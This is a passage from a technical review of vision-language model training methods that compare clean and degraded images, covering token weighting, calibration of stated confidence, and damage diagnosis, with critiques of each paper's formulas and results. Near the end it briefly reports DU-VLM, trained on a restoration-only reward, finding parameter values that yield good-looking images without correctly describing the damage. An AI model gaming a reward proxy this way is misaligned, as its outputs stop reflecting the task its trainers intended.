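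The support for the second factor is weaker than the formula suggests. The proof derives a lower bound from entropy alone, then multiplies it by a fraction that compares $D$ with its largest possible value. The bound would still hold with any other number between 0 and 1 in place of that fraction. The proof therefore supports choosing uncertain tokens, but the case for rewarding divergence has to come from experiments.

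At an anchor, RAPO blocks the model's attention to the image and to earlier anchors, without changing the pixels or hiding the other text. The reward depends on how much blocking attention changes the predictions for the next one to three tokens. The trainer treats the predictions made without the image as fixed, so the model gets no direct reward for making them worse.

On Qwen3-VL-2B, RAPO averaged 43.0 across six benchmarks, compared with 40.8 for GRPO and 41.5 for GRPO with 20% more training steps. Training on the anchors without the divergence reward also gave 41.5, so the reward added about 1.5 points. Blocking the whole image instead of using the selective mask lowered the average to 40.4. Raising the weight on the reward from 0.01 to 0.1 made training collapse, so over-optimisation remains a danger.

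Gong and colleagues also retrained PAPO and found that it performed about as well as GRPO, scoring 0.4 points lower on the 2B model and 0.1 points higher on the 8B model.

VC-OPD uses the comparison to decide how much each token should count. Feng (2026), in *VC-OPD*, works with distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher. The student writes a response, and the teacher scores every token twice, once with the original image and once with a damaged copy. The first score decides whether the token should become more or less probable. The gap between the scores,

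$$\Delta_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t \mid T_s(I), q, y_{<t}),$$

decides how strongly. A logistic function turns the gap into a weight, and the trainer rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response.

Suppose the teacher gives "37" a probability of 0.9 with the clean tag and 0.3 with the damaged one, and gives each of the other nine tokens in the response the same probability with both tags. If the threshold and temperature are both set to 0.5 for illustration, "37" gets a weight of 2.4 and each of the others gets 0.84. The student can't widen the gap by getting worse at reading damaged images, because the gap comes from the teacher's predictions.

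With a 7B teacher and a 3B student, VC-OPD averaged 48.9, against 46.6 for ordinary distillation. But VC-OPD also included a preliminary stage of training on the teacher's responses, which ordinary distillation didn't have. With that stage but without the damaged image, the average was 47.4, so the token weights account for about 1.5 points of the gain. With a 32B teacher, VC-OPD beat ordinary distillation by 2.9 points, and about three-fifths of that gain came from a single geometry benchmark.

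Feng acknowledges that a word can matter to the reasoning without depending on the image. In a response about the price tag, "but the discount has already been applied" might determine the answer, but VC-OPD would give most of those words a low weight.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Visual Credit Optimization*, apply token weights to GRPO. They mask each patch with a probability of 50% and score every sampled token with

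$$d_t = e^{\delta_t} - \delta_t - 1, \qquad \delta_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid I_{\mathrm{mask}}, q, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})}.$$

This is Schulman's formula with the ratio correctly oriented. It gives a high score to any token whose probability changes, but the score is higher for tokens that become more probable without the image. A token that the mask makes ten times less probable scores 1.4, and one that it makes ten times more probable scores 6.7. This is useful in a wrong response because it directs the penalty at words that came from the language prior, such as "yellow" for a black banana. In a correct response, however, it gives extra credit to words that the image makes less probable.

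After scaling the scores within each response, the method distributes a fixed amount of credit. By default, the weights add up to 40% of the number of tokens, so 100 tokens share 40 units, and each token receives between about 0.05 and 0.93. The trainer computes the weights separately from the update, so the model gets no direct reward for changing them. This separation also limits the added training time to about 4% over GRPO, whereas PAPO made each step 42% longer with a 7B model.

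On Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO averaged 59.2 over seven benchmarks, PAPO 64.6 and Residual Visual Credit Optimization 66.8. The scoring is lenient, since a question counts as solved if any of eight sampled responses is correct. PAPO leads GRPO by 5 points here, but Gong and colleagues found the two nearly tied with the same base model. They scored the average accuracy of eight responses, used a partly different set of benchmarks and trained for only 100 steps, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

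Removing the small minimum weight given to every token lowered MathVerse accuracy by 3.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the other ablations. Reducing the setting that controls this minimum from 0.05 to 0.01, which leaves a minimum of about 0.01, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

Qiu and colleagues also tested their model on damaged images. If their clean and damaged scores are comparable, Gaussian noise lowered the scores of both their model and the GRPO model by 4.3 points, while blur lowered them by 2.7 and 1.8 points, respectively. Their model scored higher on damaged images because it scored higher in general. Giving more credit to image-dependent tokens didn't noticeably change how much its score fell when the image got worse.

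### Which damage gives the best signal

Both weighting methods compare several ways of damaging the image. The columns below use different models and scoring rules, so results can be compared only within a column.

| Damaged copy | VC-OPD | Residual Visual Credit Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 59.2 |
| Random patches, 20% | 48.1 | – |
| Random patches, 50% | – | 66.8 |
| Random patches, 60% | 48.9 | – |
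| Completely masked | 47.6 | – |
| One region covering 60% | 48.7 | – |
| Random cutout | – | 66.1 |
| Most salient regions | 48.9 | – |
| Randomly chosen objects erased | 47.9 | – |
| Gaussian blur | 48.5 | 66.0 |
| Gaussian noise | – | 66.3 |
| Greyscale | – | 65.4 |
| Unrelated image | 44.4 | – |

Masking about half of the image works best in both columns, which is consistent with PAPO's results. With a 3B model and a weight of 0.01, PAPO averaged 49.3 with 60% of the patches masked, 48.9 with 80% and 48.5 with a black image. PAPO masks patches instead of adding Gaussian noise because heavy noise often leaves the content recognisable. In the two newer comparisons, though, noise and blur score within a point of the best mask.

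An unrelated image is the only choice that clearly hurts performance, which falls 3 points below using no damaged copy. It replaces the evidence instead of weakening it. If the other photo shows a tag reading 52, "37" becomes improbable because the price is different. If the photo has no tag, "tag" becomes improbable too. The gap then measures how much the two photos differ. Unrelated photos were also among the worst rejected images in CHiP's preference pairs.

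The greyscale result is the most puzzling. Removing the colour from a geometry diagram leaves nearly all the evidence in place, yet training with this degradation preserves 6.2 of the method's 7.6-point gain over GRPO. Because the method rescales scores within each response, even tiny changes in probability produce a full ranking of the tokens. That ranking may mostly pick out tokens the model is unsure of, which RAPO does deliberately. A version with randomly assigned weights would show how much of the gain depends on the image.

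### Why ROMA minimises what PAPO maximises

ROMA, which penalises inconsistency on degraded images, uses nearly the same KL divergence as PAPO with the opposite sign.

ROMA and PAPO can both make sense because they assume different things about the damage. ROMA assumes that the degraded image still contains enough evidence to answer the question, so a change in the output is a mistake. PAPO assumes that the mask has removed the evidence, so an unchanged output suggests that the model wasn't using the image.

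*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes another case where divergence should be minimised. It perturbs the model's internal representation of the instruction to imitate a change of wording, and penalises divergence from the output for the original prompt. The image, the content of the question and the correct answer stay the same, so the response should not change. As in other consistency losses, the trainer holds the original output fixed.

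Each question has a right amount of divergence at each severity. Suppose an ideal reader is certain of "37" on the sharp price tag and gives it a probability of $p$ on the degraded tag. The right divergence is then $-\log p$. The probabilities below are invented.

| Severity | Right probability of "37" | Right divergence | Effect of minimising | Effect of maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, digits legible | 1.00 | 0 | Correct | Penalises a correct reading |
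| 3, the 7 could be a 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | Makes the model overconfident | Pushes "37" below 0.60 |
| 4, grey smudge | 0.05 | 3.0 | Trains the model to guess | Correct up to 3.0, then excessive |

The demands conflict most at severity 3. Minimising pulls the divergence towards zero, maximising pushes it up without limit, and nothing in either objective stops it at 0.51. Even at severity 4, maximising eventually goes wrong, because some prices remain more likely than others when the tag is unreadable.

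PAPO's mask often falls into this middle range. If the digits cover four patches and each patch has a 60% chance of turning black, the mask hides all four 13% of the time, none 3% of the time, and only some of them the other 84%. With larger objects, some evidence almost always remains. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, could still answer most of the object questions in *Seeing without Looking* with three quarters of the image blacked out. PAPO would lower the probability of many of those correct answers.

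The middle range begins where the damage first makes the right answer uncertain and ends where the image adds nothing to the text. A model's accuracy gives a rough idea of where these limits are, although a better reader might still find evidence that the model misses. In the fog experiment by Fauzan and Surya, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy puts the middle range between visibilities of about 60 and 4 metres. Minimising is reasonable in thinner fog and maximising in thicker fog. In between, the model can still identify some objects but not others at the same fog setting, so a trainer would have to choose whether to minimise or maximise for each question.

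## Training confidence and diagnosis from degradation

Some methods train the model to state its confidence instead of pushing its outputs for clean and degraded images together or apart. The model can then keep answering "37" from a blurred price tag while reporting lower confidence. Other methods use the known damage as a label and train the model to describe what is wrong with the image.

### Measuring calibration

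If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups $N$ answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$. The Brier score averages $(c_i - a_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $a_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

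A third metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. At 0.5, confidence doesn't help find the errors.

Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.9, of which six are right, and ten with confidence 0.5, of which five are right. Its ECE is 0.15, its Brier score 0.29 and its AUROC 0.55. If it had assigned 0.55 to every answer, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.25, even though a constant confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

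Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked Qwen2-VL-2B to identify dishes in 100 food photos, each in a clean version and 18 degraded ones. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. When the photos had lost most of their resolution, the model still got 92 right, so its stated confidence looked well calibrated. But in that condition, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while the average probability of the answer's tokens separated them well (AUROC 0.95). In severe low light, accuracy fell to 22%, stated confidence stayed at 0.87, and neither measure separated right answers from wrong ones well.

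### Ranking-Aware Calibration

In May 2026, Cui and colleagues published a method that directly trains the confidence a model states. For each question, the model writes eight responses to the clean image and eight to a degraded copy, ending each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The trainer pairs the first response to the clean image with the first response to the degraded copy, and so on, and computes the corruption loss for each pair.

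This loss requires confidence to fall by at least $m_{\mathrm{corr}} + \alpha s$ at severity $s$ and penalises any shortfall. Cui and colleagues don't state the two settings, so this example assumes $m_{\mathrm{corr}} = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. At $s = 0.4$, confidence has to fall by at least 0.09. A model whose confidence falls from 0.92 on the sharp price tag to 0.90 on the blurred one receives a penalty of 0.07. At $s = 1$, the penalty for the same two confidences is 0.13.

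A separate ranking loss compares responses to the same image. For a right response $i$ and a wrong response $j$, it is

$$\max\big(0,\ m_{\mathrm{rank}} - (c_i - c_j)\big),$$

with $m_{\mathrm{rank}} = 0.05$. If the model answers "37" with confidence 0.90 and "31" with 0.95, the penalty is 0.10. The trainer turns both losses into adjustments to the reward, and GRPO does the rest.

The corruption loss does not depend on which answers are right. Suppose the model misreads the sharp tag as 31 with confidence 0.5, then reads a lightly blurred copy correctly with confidence 0.8. The loss penalises this pair, even though the model is more confident in the right answer. The pairing is also arbitrary, because the model generates the two responses independently.

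Cui and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions with eight kinds of image corruption, including noise, fog and JPEG compression. Half of the degraded images had a severity of 0.2, 40% had 0.4 and 10% had 0.6. They tested on six benchmarks with the same eight corruptions, so the results don't cover other kinds of corruption. In the table, "severe" averages severities from 0.6 to 1.0, and the last column averages the clean, mild and severe results.

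| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, severe (%) | ECE, clean | ECE, severe | ECE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.0 | 61.8 | 0.323 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Corruption loss added | 62.3 | 61.2 | 0.299 | 0.314 | 0.305 |
| Ranking loss added | 66.0 | 64.8 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
| Both added | 64.3 | 62.4 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.284 |

Using both losses lowers the average ECE from 0.330 to 0.284. The corruption loss alone also lowers ECE, while the ranking loss raises accuracy but slightly worsens calibration.

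However, the scores for the ranking loss alone look odd. For both Qwen2.5-VL models, they exceed GRPO's by exactly 0.030 in accuracy, 0.010 in ECE and 0.010 in Brier score on clean, mildly damaged and severely damaged images. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce differences identical to three decimal places. These rows may contain an error, so the effect of the ranking loss needs replication.

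### How far should confidence fall?

Severe corruption lowers the GRPO model's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. If the model were well calibrated, its average confidence would fall by about the same amount. The corruption loss requires a larger drop even at low severity, unless its margins are tiny. With the illustrative settings above, the required drop is 13 points at a severity of 0.8.

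ECE also improved slightly more on clean images (by 0.053) than on severely damaged ones (by 0.046). This suggests that training mostly made the model less overconfident in general.

A rough calculation supports that reading. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the published ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. For the GRPO model, this is about 0.95 on clean images and 0.96 on severely damaged ones. After training with both losses, the figures are 0.91 and 0.92. The corruption loss was supposed to make confidence fall as damage increased, but on this estimate confidence fell by about four points on both clean and severely damaged images and still didn't fall with severity.

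The Brier scores are consistent with overconfidence. A model that is right 63% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95 would score about 0.33, and the GRPO model scores 0.335 on clean images. Training with both losses improves this to 0.285, but a model that always gave a confidence of 64%, the trained model's clean accuracy, would score 0.23. The trained model is still far too confident, and neither loss sets an absolute level for confidence, since both depend only on differences.

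In the other two models, the gains seem to come mainly from more accurate answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on clean images rose from 52.7% to 59.0%, and its ECE fell from 0.319 to 0.287. By the same calculation, its average confidence rose from 0.85 before training to 0.88 after.

These averages could hide a real effect. If corruption erases the evidence for only a few questions, confidence should fall sharply on those and barely change on the rest. Reporting the average confidence on questions that the model got right before corruption and wrong afterward would show whether this happened. The published metrics include neither that average nor AUROC.

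A better test would use damage that makes accuracy collapse. In Fauzan and Surya's fog experiments, accuracy had fallen halfway to chance when visibility dropped to 12 to 16 metres. In four of the five models, confidence hadn't fallen halfway even at 1.95 metres, in fog at least six times as thick and the thickest tested. Cui and colleagues use the ImageNet-C type of fog, which hardly affected accuracy in Fauzan and Surya's experiments at any of its standard severities.

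The strength of the training corruption also matters. Cui and colleagues trained five versions of the 7B model, each at a single severity. The versions trained at 0.2 and 0.4 had lower ECE at every test severity, including the highest, than those trained at 0.6 or above. Cui and colleagues suggest that heavy corruption destabilises training and makes the model underconfident. The growing margin may also contribute, because severity only weakly predicts how much harder a question becomes. NoisyRollout also stopped helping when its noise was too strong, though it trains answers rather than stated confidence.

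Average accuracy is just as sensitive to the weight on the corruption loss, dropping from 63.4% at the chosen value of 0.3 to 58.9% at 0.4. Cui and colleagues picked the weights using the same benchmark averages they report, so the published gains are probably somewhat too high.

### Rewarding the right confidence

Cui and colleagues compare responses with each other because, they argue, a label of right or wrong is not a calibrated probability. But it doesn't have to be. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected squared error is

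$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Let $c$ be the model's stated confidence, $p$ its true chance of being right, and $a$ the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of the penalty $(c-a)^2$ is lowest when $c = p$. At $p = 0.6$, the average penalty is 0.24 for a confidence of 0.6 and 0.36 for a confidence of 0.95. If a trainer subtracts this penalty from the reward, the model therefore gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. Blurring an image then lowers the best confidence only as much as it lowers accuracy, so the trainer doesn't need a severity margin.

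Other rewards based on correctness don't have this property. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, measure confidence by how sharply the model's word probabilities concentrate, then use the reward

$$\alpha \tanh(\beta\,\Delta C) + (2a - 1)\,C,$$

where $C$ is the confidence on the clean image, scaled to a standard range, and $\Delta C$ is the raw drop in confidence on a noisy copy. The second part adds $C$ for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time, its expected value is $0.2C$, so maximum confidence pays best, although 60% would be accurate. The first part rewards a larger drop without asking whether the noise has hidden anything relevant. Du and colleagues aim the noise at regions that seem important for the question, which makes a drop more reasonable, and the tanh function limits the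 reward for very large ones. Their headline gain of 8.8% also includes a second model that helps choose the answers, so it doesn't measure the effect of this training alone.

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) uses the squared-error reward but splits confidence in two. The model first describes the image, and later states how confident it is in that description and, separately, in its reasoning. Its overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two numbers. For example, 0.9 for the reasoning and 0.3 for the description combine to 0.45, so high confidence in the reasoning only partly makes up for low confidence in the description.

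The correct answer provides a target for overall confidence, but no label says whether the visual description is right. Xiao and colleagues estimate this with a degraded image. They mask 80% of the image's patches and measure the KL divergence $D$ between the predictions for the original and masked images along the description. With $\mathcal{H}$ as the average entropy of the predictions on the original, the score is

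$$S = \log D - \log \mathcal{H},$$

apart from small constants that prevent division by zero. A high score means that the description depends on the image and that the model hesitates little over its words. The trainer converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 and trains visual confidence to match it.

This target is only a proxy for accuracy because, as with PAPO's reward, a confident misreading can score highly if it depends on the image. The trainer also standardises the scores within each batch, so the targets average around one half whether the images are sharp or heavily blurred. Only the part of the reward based on the correct answer ties confidence to accuracy.

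The trained model is still much better calibrated than the base model. Across 13 benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B's ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098, and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.76. The strongest competing method reached an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.69. These figures aren't comparable with those of Cui and colleagues, who used different models and a partly different set of tests.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, question what the calibrated model bases its confidence on. They point out that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds on each kind of question, without checking individual answers. Hiding the written reasoning lowered the untrained 4B model's confidence by 0.043 on average and raised the calibrated model's by 0.012. Replacing the image description with a different one left the untrained model's confidence nearly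 unchanged in about 40% of cases and the calibrated model's in more than 80%. This difference was much smaller for the 8B versions.

If the model's confidence doesn't depend on the written description, it can't reflect an error in that description. But these experiments changed only the text. The model may still judge readability from the image itself, so the results don't show whether blurring the image would change its confidence.

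### Robust-R1: naming the damage

A trainer who blurs an image knows exactly which operator it used and how strongly. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-R1*, use this information as a label. Their model works through a fixed sequence before it answers:

1. It names each type of damage and estimates its intensity from 0 to 1.
2. It explains how the damage affects what is visible.
3. It reasons about the question as though the image were undamaged.
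4. It states a conclusion.

The training data contains 10,000 questions about photos with 16 types of damage, including motion blur, dirty lenses, darkness and watermarks. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a quarter of the data and trained it with GRPO on the rest.

GPT-4o had the correct answer when it wrote the example responses, and it also had the clean photo when it explained the effect of the damage. An example can therefore include details that nobody could recover from the damaged copy. For an unreadable price tag, a response might mention severe blur and then give the price as 37. Training on such responses would teach the model to acknowledge the damage and guess anyway, whereas a calibrated model would express doubt.

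The diagnosis reward compares every predicted type of damage with every true one:

$$r_{\mathrm{deg}} = \sum_{i,j} \begin{cases} 1 - |s_i - \hat s_j| & \text{if the types match} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is the predicted intensity and $\hat s_j$ the true one. If the only damage is blur with an intensity of 0.6, answering "blur, 0.5" earns 0.9 and answering "noise, 0.5" earns −1.

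The formula scores correct diagnoses too low when an image has several kinds of damage, as many in this dataset do. If an image has both blur and noise, and the model identifies both with the right intensities, the two matches add 2. But the formula also compares blur with noise and noise with blur, which subtracts 2. The total is zero, the same as for identifying nothing. With three kinds of damage, a perfect diagnosis scores −3. The code may match the types more sensibly than the printed formula.

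A second reward encourages the response to have the same length as the example:

$$r_{\mathrm{len}} = 1 - \frac{|\text{response length} - \text{example length}|}{\text{example length}}.$$

If the example has 100 words and the response has 80, the length reward is 0.8. GPT-4o adjusted the length of the examples to the total intensity of the damage, because Tang and colleagues had observed that worse images needed longer reasoning. The total reward adds these two parts and has no term for a correct answer, so during reinforcement learning a response that correctly diagnoses blur but misreads the price gets the same reward as one that reads it correctly.

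On R-Bench, which tests models on realistically degraded images, the overall score rose from 48.5 to 48.9 after fine-tuning and to 50.2 after reinforcement learning. The multiple-choice part improved most. Its published percentages are consistent with 14 more correct answers out of 495, while the standard error of a single score is about 11 answers. Without the diagnosis reward, the overall score was 48.8, so that reward accounts for most of the gain from reinforcement learning, though the differences are small.

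Fine-tuning without the reasoning steps lowered the overall score to 44.7. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that explicit reasoning is essential. But about three quarters of the drop came from image captions, and training on answers alone may have made the captions too short.

They also report that their model's performance drops much less under damage than that of any model they compare it with, but their results don't support this comparison for the model they started from.

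| Benchmark and model | Clean (%) | Strongest damage (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.6 | 74.5 | 6.1 |
| MMMB, Robust-R1 | 81.4 | 75.4 | 6.1 |
| MMStar, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 48.7 | 6.1 |
| MMStar, Robust-R1 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 7.3 |
| RealWorldQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.2 | 60.7 | 4.6 |
| RealWorldQA, Robust-R1 | 67.7 | 63.3 | 4.5 |

Robust-R1 is more accurate on both clean and damaged images, but it loses about as much accuracy as the original, and more on MMStar.

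### DU-VLM: measuring the damage

VLMs can learn to diagnose damage quite precisely. *Understanding Degradation with Vision Language Model* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called DU-VLM to predict the type of damage, the physical parameters that describe it and their values. For blur, the parameter is the standard deviation of the Gaussian kernel, and for haze, the parameters are the brightness of the haze and how much light from the scene gets through. The dataset has 110,000 pairs of clean and degraded images, divided equally among low light, haze, blur and low resolution.

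DU-VLM also receives two aids that a normal VLM doesn't, a map of the image's edges and a picture of its frequency spectrum. Its reinforcement-learning reward is a product:

$$R = r_{\mathrm{type}} \cdot r_{\mathrm{key}} \cdot r_{\mathrm{rec}}.$$

The first two factors are 1 if the type and parameters are correct and 0 otherwise. A separate image generator then restores the image using the predicted values, and the third factor measures how closely the result matches the clean original. Because the factors are multiplied, a wrong diagnosis gets no reward, however good the restored image looks. Robust-R1 adds its reward terms instead, so a response of the right length still gets some reward when the diagnosis is wrong.

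The model names the type and parameters of the degradation correctly for 99.1% of test images, compared with 96.5% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Its parameter values are off by about 10% on average. When training rewarded only the restored image, diagnostic accuracy was lower, at 95.2%, apparently because the model found values that produced good-looking images without describing the degradation correctly.

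Lan and colleagues built DU-VLM to guide image restoration, and they don't test whether it answers questions about the images any better. Setting confidence takes more than an accurate diagnosis, because the model also has to work out how the damage affects the evidence for a particular question.

### Leaving unreadable characters blank

This is easier with documents, because a trainer can label how legible each character is. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does so for identity cards, receipts and other documents with added blur and occlusion. In its benchmark, KIE-HVQA, models have to extract particular pieces of text. They should copy clear characters, copy and flag damaged but recognisable ones, and replace unreadable ones with a space.

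After supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, GRPO rewards the model for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text. Each part uses the similarity

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}},$$

where the edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. Suppose the 3 on a price tag is clear and a stain hides the second digit. The correct output is "3" followed by a space. Answering "37" requires one change in two characters, so its similarity is 0.5, even if the price really is 37. A lucky guess therefore earns less than an honest blank, unlike in ordinary training, which rewards only matches with the original label.

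The trained 7B model averaged 58.1 on the benchmark, compared with 30.2 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fine-tuning alone reached 52.2, so reinforcement learning added about 6 of the 28 points that separate the model from GPT-4o. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from practice with the required format, since the other models were only given instructions for it. The improvement over the original model is uncertain because the published table lists identical scores for two Qwen2.5-VL models of very different sizes, presumably because one row was copied by mistake.

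Learning to leave blanks did little harm to ordinary reading. On three parts of OCRBench, a standard test of reading text in images, the original and trained models both scored around 180, within two points of each other.

The model scored 61.3 on unclear characters when the reward included all three parts. When the reward covered only clear characters, it scored 44.2, well below the 57.3 it had reached with fine-tuning alone. If the run with the clear-only reward started from the fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning undid some of what the model had learned about damaged text. The score for unclear characters combines recognisable and unreadable ones, though, so it doesn't show how often the model left a blank when it should have.
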